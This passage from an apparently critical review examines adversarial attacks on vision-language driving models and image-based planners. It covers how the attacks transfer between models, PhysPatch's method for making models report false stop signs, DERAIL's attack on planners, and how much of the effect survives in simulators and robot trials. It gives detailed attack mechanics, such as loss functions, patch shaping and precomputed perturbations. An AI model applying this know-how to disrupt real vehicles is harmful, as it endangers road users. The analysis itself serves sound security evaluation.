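The result shows that an object in the scene can change a model's reasoning and actions together, in a direction the attacker has chosen. Because the attack optimises both, the result doesn't establish that the false reasoning causes the false movement. Huang and colleagues also use "reasoning" for intermediate results such as a box around the object to grasp or a sketch of the arm's movement. Grasping requires the object's location, so it's not surprising that GraspVLA follows such a box almost every time. Alpamayo's reasoning is a single sentence without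 coordinates, and its path generator can get the same information from the images.

Huang and colleagues did not test a driving model, and their pattern lay on a table in front of the robot, whereas a car passes a roadside pattern in seconds. An attacker with Alpamayo's weights could use the same method but would have little reason to change the car's path through the text, since they could also use gradients to find changes to the camera image that alter the path directly. False reasoning would then serve mainly to keep the driver from intervening.

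## Whether an attack carries over to other models

When a carmaker keeps its model's weights secret, an attacker has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it carrying over. If Wang and colleagues are right that querying a car's model is impractical, the attacker also can't test the attack beforehand. If attacks transfer well, secrecy offers little protection, and one billboard could affect cars from several makers. Otherwise, the white-box results apply mainly to models with public weights.

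Researchers usually express transfer as a ratio, but there are two ways to calculate it. Let D(s→t) be the damage that an attack computed on surrogate s does to target t. The ratio

D(s→t) / D(s→s)

shows how much of its effect an attack keeps when it moves to a new model. The ratio

D(s→t) / D(t→t)

shows how much of the damage an attacker can still do without the target's weights. This one is more useful to a carmaker deciding whether to publish them. It is also the right one for comparing Dolphins and DriveLM, whose scores are on different scales.

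### How much of ADvLM's effect survives

Zhang and colleagues computed noise on Dolphins and tested it on DriveLM, then did the reverse. The table compares the resulting drops in score with those under white-box attacks.

| Target | Attack | Drop, white-box | Drop after transfer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | ADvLM | 16.97 | 7.49 | 44% |
| DriveLM | PGD | 14.06 | 4.45 | 32% |
| DriveLM | FGSM | 0.54 | 4.81 | – |
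| Dolphins | ADvLM | 9.64 | 3.09 | 32% |
| Dolphins | PGD | 9.03 | 2.10 | 23% |
| Dolphins | FGSM | −0.98 | 1.47 | – |

After transfer, ADvLM loses more than half of its effect on DriveLM and about two-thirds on Dolphins. It still does more damage than PGD, but by only one point on Dolphins.

With FGSM, noise computed on Dolphins did about nine times as much damage to DriveLM as noise computed on DriveLM itself. This is hard to explain as a property of the attack and suggests that scores can shift by several points for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the 7.49 points comes from the attack's design.

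The attack also transferred better on some of the measures in the total than on others. On DriveLM, the transferred attack had 27% of the white-box attack's effect on accuracy for definite questions and 45% of its effect on ChatGPT's rating, but it lowered the object-matching score slightly more than the white-box attack did.

Wang and colleagues later repeated the transfer test between the two models and got a different pattern. ADvLM lowered Dolphins' score by 6.35 points, twice as much as in the original test. It lowered DriveLM's score by 4.22 points, or about 3.6 with the original weighting, but did not change its accuracy on definite questions. They used 160 steps instead of 50, and their version of DriveLM may have been different. Relative to the original white-box drops, ADvLM would have kept about 66% of its effect on Dolphins and 21% on DriveLM. The original figures of 44% and 32%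 are therefore rough estimates and don't establish which model resists transfer better.

### Shared encoders and similar training

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the models share an image encoder. If a carmaker uses a public encoder unchanged, an attacker can calculate which embeddings the car's language model will receive.

Different encoders may also be vulnerable to the same attack if they learned similar features from similar images and captions. A change that makes one encoder represent a red light as green may then do the same to another. A carmaker can switch encoders to defend against attacks that depend on a shared encoder, but this would help little if similar training is enough for an attack to carry over.

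Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, consider the shared encoder the main cause. They reused the simulated crossing and highway from their earlier comparison of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, but computed a separate patch for each model and tested each patch on all three. The table shows how often the models recommended the unsafe action at the crossing.

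| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

They conclude that attacks transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, two models they describe as CLIP-based, but this conclusion depends on an error in calculating the transfer ratio. They define the ratio as the success rate on the target model divided by the rate on the surrogate. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, that gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but they report 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's own rate of 84.4.

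With the correct figure, the ratio averaged over both directions is 0.91 for LeapVAD and OmniDrive, 0.86 for Dolphins and LeapVAD, and 0.75 for Dolphins and OmniDrive. The pairs rank in the same order on the highway and with the other way of calculating the ratio. Transfer is therefore strongest between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, one of which is supposedly CLIP-based while the other was meant to be different.

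The encoders don't fall into two clear groups. Dolphins uses the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. Fernandez and colleagues list an entire VLM, Qwen-VL-7B, as LeapVAD's vision encoder. OmniDrive uses EVA-02-L, which Fernandez and colleagues also call EVA-CLIP, so it may be related to CLIP too. They attribute 77 to 82% of the models' vulnerability to the vision encoder, but a weak encoder can make a model vulnerable without being the reason attacks transfer.

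Each rate in the table comes from five approaches to the crossing, with 8 to 12 frames each. Even if all the frames were independent, a rate of 65% would be uncertain by about 13 points, too much to rank the pairs. As in the earlier comparison, no random pattern was tested, so some of the apparent transfer may not come from the computed patterns. A universal patch computed for all three models at once succeeded 64 to 70% of the time, slightly less often on each model than the best patch computed for another model.

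Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on surrogates, though only with Dolphins as the target. They computed CAD's noise on five models that link images and text. Without an attack, Dolphins scored 44.88.

| Surrogate | Dolphins' score under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.67 | 10.21 |
| BLIP | 34.74 | 10.14 |
| CoCa | 35.10 | 9.78 |
| ALBEF | 39.94 | 4.94 |
| VLMo | 41.45 | 3.43 |

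Attacks on Dolphins worked about as well with BLIP or CoCa as the surrogate as with CLIP, even though Dolphins uses a CLIP encoder. The differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so an attacker apparently doesn't need the same encoder to achieve most of the effect. This evidence is somewhat weakened because CLIP comes in several versions, and the surrogate may not have been identical to Dolphins' encoder.

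Similar training is a more plausible explanation, but it needs to specify which aspects of training matter. Wang and colleagues credit CLIP's success to contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. However, ALBEF also uses contrastive learning, as Bin Jahlan and colleagues note, and it was only half as effective. The five surrogates differ in design, size and training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

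Another result, from Bin Jahlan and colleagues, doesn't fit the shared-encoder explanation. They computed the second stage of their video attack on LanguageBind, which extends the same CLIP encoder that Dolphins uses. Adding this stage made no real difference against Dolphins, but on the BDD100K videos it raised the success rate from 45% to 84.2% against Qwen2.5-VL and from 32.6% to 71% against Video-LLaVA.

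They suggest that training on driving scenes makes Dolphins more robust. Another possible reason is that Dolphins describes most scenes in similar phrases. Because the test only measures how much the wording changes, Dolphins could then seem robust even if its descriptions were wrong.

The published information is not enough to judge the encoder's role for several other models in these tests. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's encoder, and Wang and colleagues identify their DriveLM only by its language model, LLaMA. A better experiment would be to train driving models that differ only in their encoders and attack them all with the same images.

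### CAD and ADvLM on general-purpose models

Wang and colleagues found that CAD also transferred to four general-purpose VLMs on the Dolphins benchmark. Their comparison included ADvLM. The table shows their results beside those of Zhang and colleagues, who used DriveLM's questions and computed the noise on DriveLM.

| Model | CAD, Dolphins benchmark | ADvLM, Dolphins benchmark | ADvLM, DriveLM questions |
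|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 41.69 → 32.34 | 41.69 → 36.31 | not tested |
| LLaVA | 45.50 → 36.90 | 45.50 → 44.97 | 48.77 → 30.83 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.21 → 26.82 | 30.21 → 30.05 | 46.23 → 30.52 |
| GPT-4o | 47.61 → 33.90 | 47.61 → 45.50 | not tested |
| GPT-4V | not tested | not tested | 49.89 → 35.13 |

CAD lowered GPT-4o's score by 28.8%, InstructBLIP's by 22.4%, LLaVA's by 18.9% and MiniGPT-4's by 11.2%. (The paper's text gives 13.5% for LLaVA, but that is DriveLM's figure.) AnyAttack, the strongest competing attack on GPT-4o, lowered that model's score only to 39.57.

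Wang and colleagues observe that better models seem to be less robust. But the four models all scored between 27 and 37 after the attack, and MiniGPT-4 started at only 30, so its score had little room to fall. A model can also earn some points by guessing from the question alone. Scores for blank images would show how close the attacked models came to that level. Besides being attacked, GPT-4o wrote the false accounts behind the attack and rated some of the answers. Using other models for these tasks would make its result more convincing.

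ADvLM lowered GPT-4V's score by 14.76 points in one paper and GPT-4o's by only 2.11 in the other. The smaller drop is not much larger than the variation between runs. The change from GPT-4V to GPT-4o can't fully explain the difference, because the drops also shrank for two models tested in both papers. LLaVA's went from 17.94 points to 0.53, and MiniGPT-4's from 15.71 to 0.16.

The two benchmarks also have different scoring rules, and DriveLM's questions concern still images while the Dolphins benchmark uses video. Zhang and colleagues computed the noise with DriveLM as the surrogate when attacking DriveLM's own questions, which may have helped the attacks. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues used either Dolphins or DriveLM for the attacks that needed a surrogate, and they computed the noise in more steps.

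AttackVLM helps narrow down the cause of the gap because both papers tested it and it doesn't require the weights of either driving model. It lowered GPT-4V's score by 12.97 points and GPT-4o's by 1.93, almost the same contrast as for ADvLM, so much of the gap probably comes from the tests and the target models. The figures don't show that ADvLM stopped working on GPT-4o, or that GPT-4o is more robust than GPT-4V. To find out, researchers would have to attack both models with the same images and score the answers in the same way.

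### A lower score and a chosen action

A lower score shows that an attack has made a model's answers worse, but not what the car would do. Worse answers may be enough for an attacker who wants any kind of malfunction. An attacker who wants a car to accelerate at a particular crossing needs a specific error to transfer, which is harder because the surrogate and target models must misinterpret the altered image in the same way.

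CAD aims at a specific false account of the scene, but Wang and colleagues measured its transfer to general-purpose models by total score, so their results don't show how often a model accepted that account or chose the matching manoeuvre. In their patch comparison, Fernandez and colleagues did measure a dangerous action they had chosen in advance. Guo, Jia and colleagues also chose the error in advance in *PhysPatch* (2025; published by AAAI in March 2026), and they tested their attack on many more models.

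### PhysPatch: making other models see a stop sign

PhysPatch is designed to make a model report a stop sign where there is none. To find a surface for a patch, software first divides the camera image into numbered regions, and GPT-4o chooses one that would suit an advertisement. The region should be large, flat and unobstructed, such as the front of a building or the side of a parked vehicle.

The attack then determines the shape of the patch. It gives each pixel a value that is highest at the centre of the region, (x₀, y₀):

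Φ(x, y) = exp( −[ (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² ] / 2σ² )

The patch covers all pixels whose value is above a threshold. In each round, the attack raises the value of pixels that would help fool the surrogates and slightly raises the threshold. The patch shrinks towards the most useful pixels until it covers at most 14,400 pixels, or 1% of a 1600 × 900 image.

This procedure finds surfaces that look suitable, but it doesn't check whether the attacker can reach them or whether a vehicle will still be there when the target car arrives. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes may have no suitable surface.

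To fill the patch, the attack uses a picture of the target, which GPT-4o draws from a description. It then changes the pixels of the patch so that three versions of CLIP give the road scene and the target picture similar features:

L = Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(gᵢ, gᵢ*) ] + η · Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(fᵢ, fᵢ*) ], with η = 1

Here i stands for one of the three surrogates, g for its features of the whole image, and f for its features of individual parts. The asterisk marks the features of the target picture. Using several surrogates helps the attack transfer because a pattern that works on only one does little to lower the total.

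The features f then go through truncated singular value decomposition, which breaks a large table of numbers into patterns and keeps only the strongest, in this case ten. The idea is that different encoders represent the main patterns in an image similarly but differ in the details. Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for this, but it assumes that one encoder's features are roughly a rotated and rescaled version of another's. It is an open question whether that holds for the encoders in commercial models.

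In each round, the attack also takes a random crop covering 50 to 90% of the scene's area and enlarges it. This prevents the pattern from depending on exact pixel positions. The crop always contains the centre of the patch, because a crop without the patch would provide no gradient for improving it.

These refinements have modest effects. In tests on four models, leaving out the decomposition, the special cropping or the changes in shape lowered the success rate by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Most of the progress came earlier, with M-Attack, which already combined several surrogates, a target picture and random crops. Against GPT-4o, older attacks succeeded in at most 5.8% of cases, M-Attack in 29.4%, FOA-Attack in 34.3% and PhysPatch in 40.3%.

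Guo and colleagues tested three open models, five commercial ones and four that reason at length before answering, using 992 nuScenes images without a stop sign. For perception, the model had to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. For planning, it had to choose between braking, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going straight, and give a reason. The table shows the success rates for eight of the models.

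| Model | Type | Perception | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | open | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | open | 37.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | open | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | commercial | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | commercial | 26.1% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | commercial | 14.5% | 11.8% or 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| QVQ-Plus | reasoning | 29.2% | 23.3% |

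The paper gives two different planning results for Claude Sonnet 4. The lower one matches the result for the model's reasoning version and may be a copying error. For the other four models, planning rates ranged from 10.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-Max to 21.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These rates are notable because the digital patch covered only about 1% of the image and could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Without an attack, no model reported a stop sign in the perception test. An attack built on CLIP can therefore make commercial models report a specific false object, although it failed on most images for every model.

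The planning results are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues say they counted a success only when the model acted because of the false sign. But GPT-4o judged the answers, and its instructions allowed it to pass an answer that mentioned a stop sign in traffic, even if the car didn't clearly stop. This may be one reason the planning rates are so close to the perception rates. Comparing the share of answers that chose braking with and without the patch would be a clearer measure.

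Stopping is also a relatively easy action to induce, because the false sign gives the model a reason to brake and nothing else in the scene has to be hidden. To make a car accelerate towards a pedestrian, an attacker would have to suppress or override evidence that the model can see. Guo and colleagues also tested attacks that targeted a speed limit sign and a pedestrian crossing sign, which succeeded against GPT-4o in 35% and 42% of 100 images, respectively. These attacks also add an object, so success with false signs doesn't show that attacks causing more dangerous manoeuvres would transfer as well.

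In a small physical test, Guo and colleagues printed patches and photographed them in ten street scenes. They designed the patches to work despite changes in angle, size and light, and chose colours that a printer can reproduce.

| Model | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
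| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across the four models, successes fell from 15 to 8 out of 40. The numbers are too small for precise rates, but they show that some printed patches can fool a model the attacker never used to compute them. The photographs don't show how the attack would work from a moving car.

PhysPatch also does not establish whether the attack transfers to models trained for driving. Guo and colleagues excluded Dolphins and DriveLM because they consider these models too closely fitted to particular datasets. That is a reasonable objection to using them as general benchmarks, but a carmaker's model would probably also have special training on driving data. Such training might weaken or strengthen the model's response to a false stop sign.

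### Tests on older models

The results for GPT-4V, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash are for older models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since these tests. InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and the early versions of LLaVA are older still. Even a paper from October 2026, by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, tested older models (Video-LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Dolphins).

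The PhysPatch results weakly suggest that newer models are harder to fool. On the planning question, the attack succeeded 37.4% of the time against GPT-4o, 25.4% against GPT-4.1 and 17.5% against o3. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that doesn't reason at length, was more resistant than all three. An attacker can replace the CLIP surrogates with newer encoders, so a low success rate for an old attack on a new model wouldn't show that the model is robust.

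Older encoders may remain in use for longer than the commercial models in these tests. Dolphins appeared in 2023 with an encoder from the CLIP family, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. A carmaker that builds on a public encoder could keep it in its cars for years, giving attackers time to study the same weights.

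## How much of the danger survives in a moving car

A lower score under attack doesn't show that a car would crash. CAD, for example, left DriveLM's accuracy on definite questions unchanged, and almost all the lost points came from object matching and the wording test. None of the ten other attacks that Wang and colleagues compared lowered the accuracy either. It was always 70.00 or 71.43, a difference of one question if the test contained 70.

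If an attack makes DriveLM give the wrong coordinates for a traffic light as the car approaches it on red, the model's score falls, but it can still report the light as red and brake. If it reports the light as green, it may brake anyway because it detects the crossing cars. The plan becomes unsafe only if the model decides to drive on. Even then, the car collides only if the plan lasts long enough to take it into the junction, another vehicle is in the way, and nothing else stops it. At 20 decisions a second, a car at 50 km/h travels only 0.7 metres before the next decision can correct a wrong one.

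### LMDrive in the simulator

Closed-loop tests show whether errors last. Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran them with corrupted prompts, while the two main attacks on camera images were tested on LMDrive in the CARLA simulator. Wang and colleagues ran LMDrive three times under each condition on a set of short routes. The table gives the averages, with the reported spread in brackets. SGA is a general attack on models that link images and text.

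| Attack | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.29 (±0.53) | 59.32% (±6.69) | 0.86 (±0.07) |
| CAD | 39.99 (±0.85) | 54.59% (±2.10) | 0.77 (±0.02) |
| SGA | 42.92 (±2.16) | 54.89% (±2.38) | 0.82 (±0.01) |
| AnyAttack | 46.91 (±2.49) | 59.67% (±3.77) | 0.81 (±0.03) |
| ADvLM | 46.99 (±3.85) | 59.99% (±0.98) | 0.82 (±0.02) |

CAD lowered the driving score by 9.3 points, or 19%, far more than the score varied between runs. It's less clear what caused the drop. Route completion fell by less than it varied without an attack, and the infraction score fell by only slightly more than it varied. The driving score without an attack was much steadier than these two components. This can happen if the car commits more offences in the runs where it gets further, but with three runs it may also be luck.

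A drop of 9 points is not unusual for LMDrive. In Hamid and colleagues' tests on a different set of routes, a harmless paraphrase of the instructions lowered its score by 15 points.

Wang and colleagues say they attacked the camera images every 50 frames, or every 2.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. They may have altered only one frame in 50, in which case brief interference with 2% of the images was enough to cause the damage. Or they may have calculated new noise every 50 frames and left it in place, so that the model received altered images continuously. Even a single altered frame could have a lasting effect, because LMDrive's language model also processes image tokens from earlier frames.

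The ranking of the attacks changed once the model was driving. AnyAttack had lowered the answer scores of both Dolphins and DriveLM more than SGA had, but SGA did more damage to LMDrive's driving. Wang and colleagues attribute such changes to the instability of the simulation, which is plausible given the spread. It's also possible that answer scores are a poor guide to how well an attack disrupts driving.

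Zhang and colleagues tested ADvLM with full access to LMDrive's weights, on the shortest set of routes. They averaged five runs for each condition, but their main results omit the spread between runs and how often they altered the images. The offence rates in the table are probably per kilometre, the usual unit on CARLA's leaderboard.

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
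| Infraction score | 0.787 | 0.721 | 0.608 | 0.599 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.832 | 0.663 | 1.454 | 2.954 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 1.989 | 4.494 | 5.704 | 6.869 |
| Red-light violations | 0.654 | 0.785 | 1.321 | 1.473 |
| Departures from the road | 1.437 | 4.577 | 5.203 | 5.188 |

ADvLM raised the rate of collisions with vehicles to 3.6 times its normal level. It caused about twice as many of these collisions as PGD, although it was barely stronger on the infraction score. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread, so it's impossible to tell how reliable that difference is. They also don't report route completion, which matters if the rates are per kilometre, because a car that hits another vehicle once and gets stuck after 340 metres has a rate of 2.9 collisions per kilometre.

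FGSM barely lowered DriveLM's and Dolphins' answer scores in the white-box test, but in the simulator it more than doubled LMDrive's collisions with fixed objects and tripled its departures from the road. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but an attack that seems harmless in a question-and-answer test may still be dangerous when the model's output controls the car. Collisions with vehicles fell slightly under FGSM, perhaps because a car that has left the road meets less traffic.

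In one example from ADvLM, the car left its route and veered into a petrol station. In one from CAD, it turned left where it had previously driven straight on, and hit a fence. However, LMDrive also drove badly without an attack, hitting about two fixed objects per kilometre, if kilometres are the unit. A more competent model might recover from errors that LMDrive can't correct, so the attacks may not affect it as much. Neither paper tested random noise of the same strength in the simulator.

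### A test vehicle and two small robots

Zhang and colleagues also tested ADvLM on a prototype autonomous vehicle with a single colour camera. They gave Dolphins the prompt "go straight", and software translated the model's high-level commands into signals for the chassis. They completed ten runs with the attack and ten without it, all in daylight. The vehicle left its intended route in seven of the attacked runs and in none of the others.

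A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If the runs were independent, the true rate of diversion could be from about 35% to 93% with the attack, and up to 31% without it. The result concerns departures from a route, and Zhang and colleagues report no collisions.

Zhang and colleagues used a real vehicle, but their attack was digital. They added the noise directly to the camera data, so the light, the lens and the distance to an object could not weaken the attack. They write that the camera failed to capture important features of the road. But the noise entered after the camera had recorded the image, so the model more likely failed to recognise those features.

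The noise was generated in real time, so an attacker would need enough computing power to keep up with the car. Each of the 50 steps in the digital tests requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. The description of the vehicle trial omits the vehicle's speed and the delay between frames, so it's unclear how demanding the test was.

Only two of the seven diversions triggered a warning and braking within half a second. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what system produced these responses. If the model itself produced them, they offer little reassurance, because another attack could suppress them. If an independent system did, it failed to respond that quickly to the other five diversions.

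Wang and colleagues printed adversarial patches and attached them to a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle. Two small robots, JetBot and LIMO, drove around a track built for the experiment. The vision-language model Dolphins used the camera image to generate a command such as "Keep going straight", which the language model LLaMA converted into wheel speeds and steering angles. The table shows how many runs each robot completed without a collision.

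| Robot and route | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot, route 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| JetBot, route 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| JetBot, route 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| LIMO, route 1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LIMO, route 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LIMO, route 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

The completion rate fell 61.1 percentage points, from 72.2% to 11.1%. Treating all 36 runs as independent gives a range of roughly 29 to 78 points for the true fall. But three runs on the same route with the same robot are likely to have similar results, and there were only six combinations of robot and route. The rate fell in all six, which makes a real effect likely. The results are of little use for estimating how large the fall would be on other routes or with other patches.

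The failure rate of 28% without patches also affects how to read this fall. If the patches never rescued a run, the share of otherwise successful runs that they spoiled is

(88.9% − 27.8%) / (100% − 27.8%) = 84.6%

This figure measures how strongly the patches affected these robots, while the 61-point fall measures how many more runs failed. Neither predicts the effect on a car that almost never fails without an attack. In a system that already fails in more than a quarter of runs, many decisions may be so close that a small disturbance changes them.

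The runs without an attack had no patches. A blank or randomly coloured patch of the same size would have been a better comparison, because a patch of any pattern can make a stop sign harder to recognise by covering part of it. The attackers also computed the patches using photographs they had taken of the sign and the obstacle on the track. An attacker on a public street could do the same, but the background would change more with traffic and the time of day.

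Patch size probably matters as well, so a small sticker may have little effect. In a separate test on images of traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that patches 10% as long as the image's side lowered Dolphins' score from 56.56 to 54.17, while patches 25% as long lowered it to 46.54.

In one example, LIMO drove straight into the obstacle vehicle. In another, JetBot drove past the stop sign. Wang and colleagues defined success as completing the route without a collision, so ignoring a stop sign would not count as a failure by itself. Both robots had radar, but the control system as described relied on Dolphins' reading of the camera image, so the trial tested the model without an independent check.

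### Planners without a language stage

A carmaker may not avoid these failures by using a conventional planner, because planners that don't use language can also be attacked. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that turn camera images into paths without reading or producing text. Their attack, DERAIL, exploits the way these planners choose between candidate paths.

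Each planner chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths, from 20 to 16,384 depending on the model. A neural network scores the paths using features from the camera images, and the highest score wins. If "follow the truck" scores 2.0 and "accelerate towards the truck" scores 1.9, a small change to the features can reverse the choice, even if it barely changes either score.

Choosing the highest score provides no useful gradient, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the choice the same. The attacker therefore replaces the choice with a weighted average during the calculation:

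τ̂ = Σᵥ wᵥ τᵥ, where wᵥ is proportional to exp(β · ℓᵥ)

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and β determines how strongly the best-scoring paths dominate the average. The attack alters the image to push this average towards fast forward movement, sideways drift or abrupt braking. The planner still selects a single path.

Bouzidi and colleagues used a noise budget of 8/255 and altered only the front camera's images. They also computed a patch and pasted it onto nearby vehicles in the images. The NAVSIM benchmark simulates the chosen path in a recorded scene and checks for collisions that are the car's fault. Surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car, and the planner gets no new images along the way, so the test is less realistic than a full closed-loop drive. The table gives the collision rates, with separate baselines for the noise and patch tests because they used different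 scenes.

| Planner | No attack (noise test) | DERAIL noise | No attack (patch test) | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives a maximum collision rate of 60.4%, but the highest collision rate in the main comparison is 50.7%. The 60.4% figure matches the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.

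Removing the language stage therefore doesn't protect a planner from altered camera images, though it does remove attacks that rely on instructions, written signs or conversation. These results can't show which type of planner is more robust, because the same test wasn't run on any language model.

The table also shows that the attack can be much weaker when the attacker has to use a patch. DERAIL's noise added 37 points to DiffusionDrive's collision rate, while its patch added 12. For GTRS-DP, the noise added 39 points and the patch added 1. These patches were added to the images digitally, so printing them and filming them from a moving car would probably weaken them further. The random patch hardly changed the average collision rates, which is good evidence that the computed pattern matters.

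Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in the driving score as a successful attack, so their success rates are much less informative. By that measure, even the random patch succeeded in 42 to 55% of the driving logs.

### Grain, speed and weather

Noise at ε = 0.1 can leave visible grain in an image, but this matters little when an attacker writes the noise into the data stream. Pedestrians can't see the grain, and passengers can see it only if the car displays the camera image. It would matter mainly if software checked the image quality or an investigator examined the recordings after a crash.

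Less visible noise can also cause much of the damage. At ε = 0.02, or about five brightness levels, Wang and colleagues lowered Dolphins' score from 44.88 to 40.48 and DriveLM's from 53.55 to 48.16. These drops were 43% and 75% as large as those in their main test at ε = 0.1, although they computed the weaker noise with a slightly extended version of CAD. In one of Bouzidi and colleagues' tests on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was about 11% without an attack, 30% with a budget of 2/255 and 51% with 8/255. Increasing the budget to 32/255 added only four percentage points.

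Higher speed shortens the time in which a patch can influence the model. Fernandez and colleagues' simulated patches worked only within about 30 metres, which a car covers in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h. At its usual pace, Dolphins would produce one or two answers in that time. A patch might therefore work less often at higher speed, but a faster car also has less time to correct a wrong decision and does more harm in a collision.

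Noise in the data stream has no such range limit, though the attacker has to keep up with the changing images. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds to compute the noise for a frame. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in that time, so the noise would arrive too late. They therefore also computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. It caused 72 to 78% as many additional collisions as noise computed separately for each frame for DiffusionDrive, GTRS-DP and GTRS-Aug, but only 16% as many for GTRS-Dense. An attacker with access to the camera data may therefore not need to compute anything while the car is moving.

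Rain, glare and dirt can hide a printed pattern or change its colours, so bad weather would probably weaken many patches, though not noise that enters the system after the camera. Bad weather can also make the model less certain about the scene, so that a small disturbance may be enough to change its plan. The hardware trials don't show which effect is stronger, as Zhang and colleagues tested only in daylight and Wang and colleagues used one artificial track. CARLA can vary the weather, and LMDrive's training data include 21 kinds of environmental conditions, but neither paper reports its driving results by weather.

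### Extra sensors that share the same network

Several cameras can help if at least one records the hazard without the attacker's pattern. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a case that favours the defender, with noise on only one of three cameras. Noise on the front camera still raised GTRS-DP's collision rate from 15% to 54%. The rate was 25% with noise on the left camera and 19% with noise on the right.

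DiffusionDrive had a collision rate of 41% when the noise was on either side camera, almost as high as the 44% for the front camera. The clean front image did not prevent the error because the planner processes all three images together. A separate system that compared what each camera showed might have detected the contradiction, but adding cameras does not by itself provide that check.

The same problem applies to LiDAR. LMDrive receives LiDAR data and images from four cameras. CAD altered only the images, so the LiDAR data were presumably correct, yet the driving score still fell. According to *LMDrive*, the model arranges the LiDAR features as a map of the surroundings, uses them to draw matching information from the camera images, and passes the combined result to the language model. The language model can therefore receive a correct distance and a false traffic light in the same set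 of tokens.

During training, LMDrive's encoder also learns to detect objects and the state of traffic lights, but the finished model doesn't use these outputs when it drives. They could have helped a separate program detect that the path led towards an object. However, they depend partly on the cameras, so an attack might have falsified them too.

An independent LiDAR system would help against some attacks because a printed pattern doesn't change the shape of the object that carries it. LiDAR could still detect a painted car or a person in front of a patched bus shelter. It would be less useful against others, since it can't detect whether a traffic light is red and usually can't help determine whether an order on a sign is genuine. It would also be of little use if the car gave more weight to the camera-based plan.

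A detailed map could stop the car from leaving the road. Departures from the road and collisions with fixed objects made up a large part of the extra offences in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, and the drive into the petrol station is an obvious case for a map check. But a map doesn't show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, and it shows where a traffic light is but not its current colour.

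The car also has to know its position on the map. If it calculates that position from the attacked camera's images, the position may be wrong in the same way as the plan. Satellite positioning or wheel sensors could provide a second estimate, although an error of a few metres in that estimate could put the car in the wrong lane.

A neural network that assesses safety can fail along with the planner if it relies on the same images. The planner GTRS-Aug has separate outputs that estimate whether a path will lead to a collision or leave the road. DERAIL still raised the planner's rate of leaving the road from 0.4% to 47.9%. GTRS-Aug included these safety estimates in its scores, but calculated the estimates from features that the attack had corrupted.

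### Emergency braking and the driver

Many cars have an emergency braking system that works separately from the route planner. Whether it would help depends on where it gets its measurements. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on OpenPilot, software that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. OpenPilot is not a VLM, but the paper shows how an attack on a camera can affect the systems meant to prevent an accident.

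Chen and colleagues calculate the time to collision as the distance to the car ahead divided by the difference in speed. For a car travelling at V metres per second, emergency braking begins when this time falls below V/3.8 seconds and reaches full force at V/9.8 seconds. If the car is travelling at 80 km/h behind another at 48 km/h, braking starts at 5.9 seconds and reaches full force at 2.3 seconds, when the cars are about 20 metres apart.

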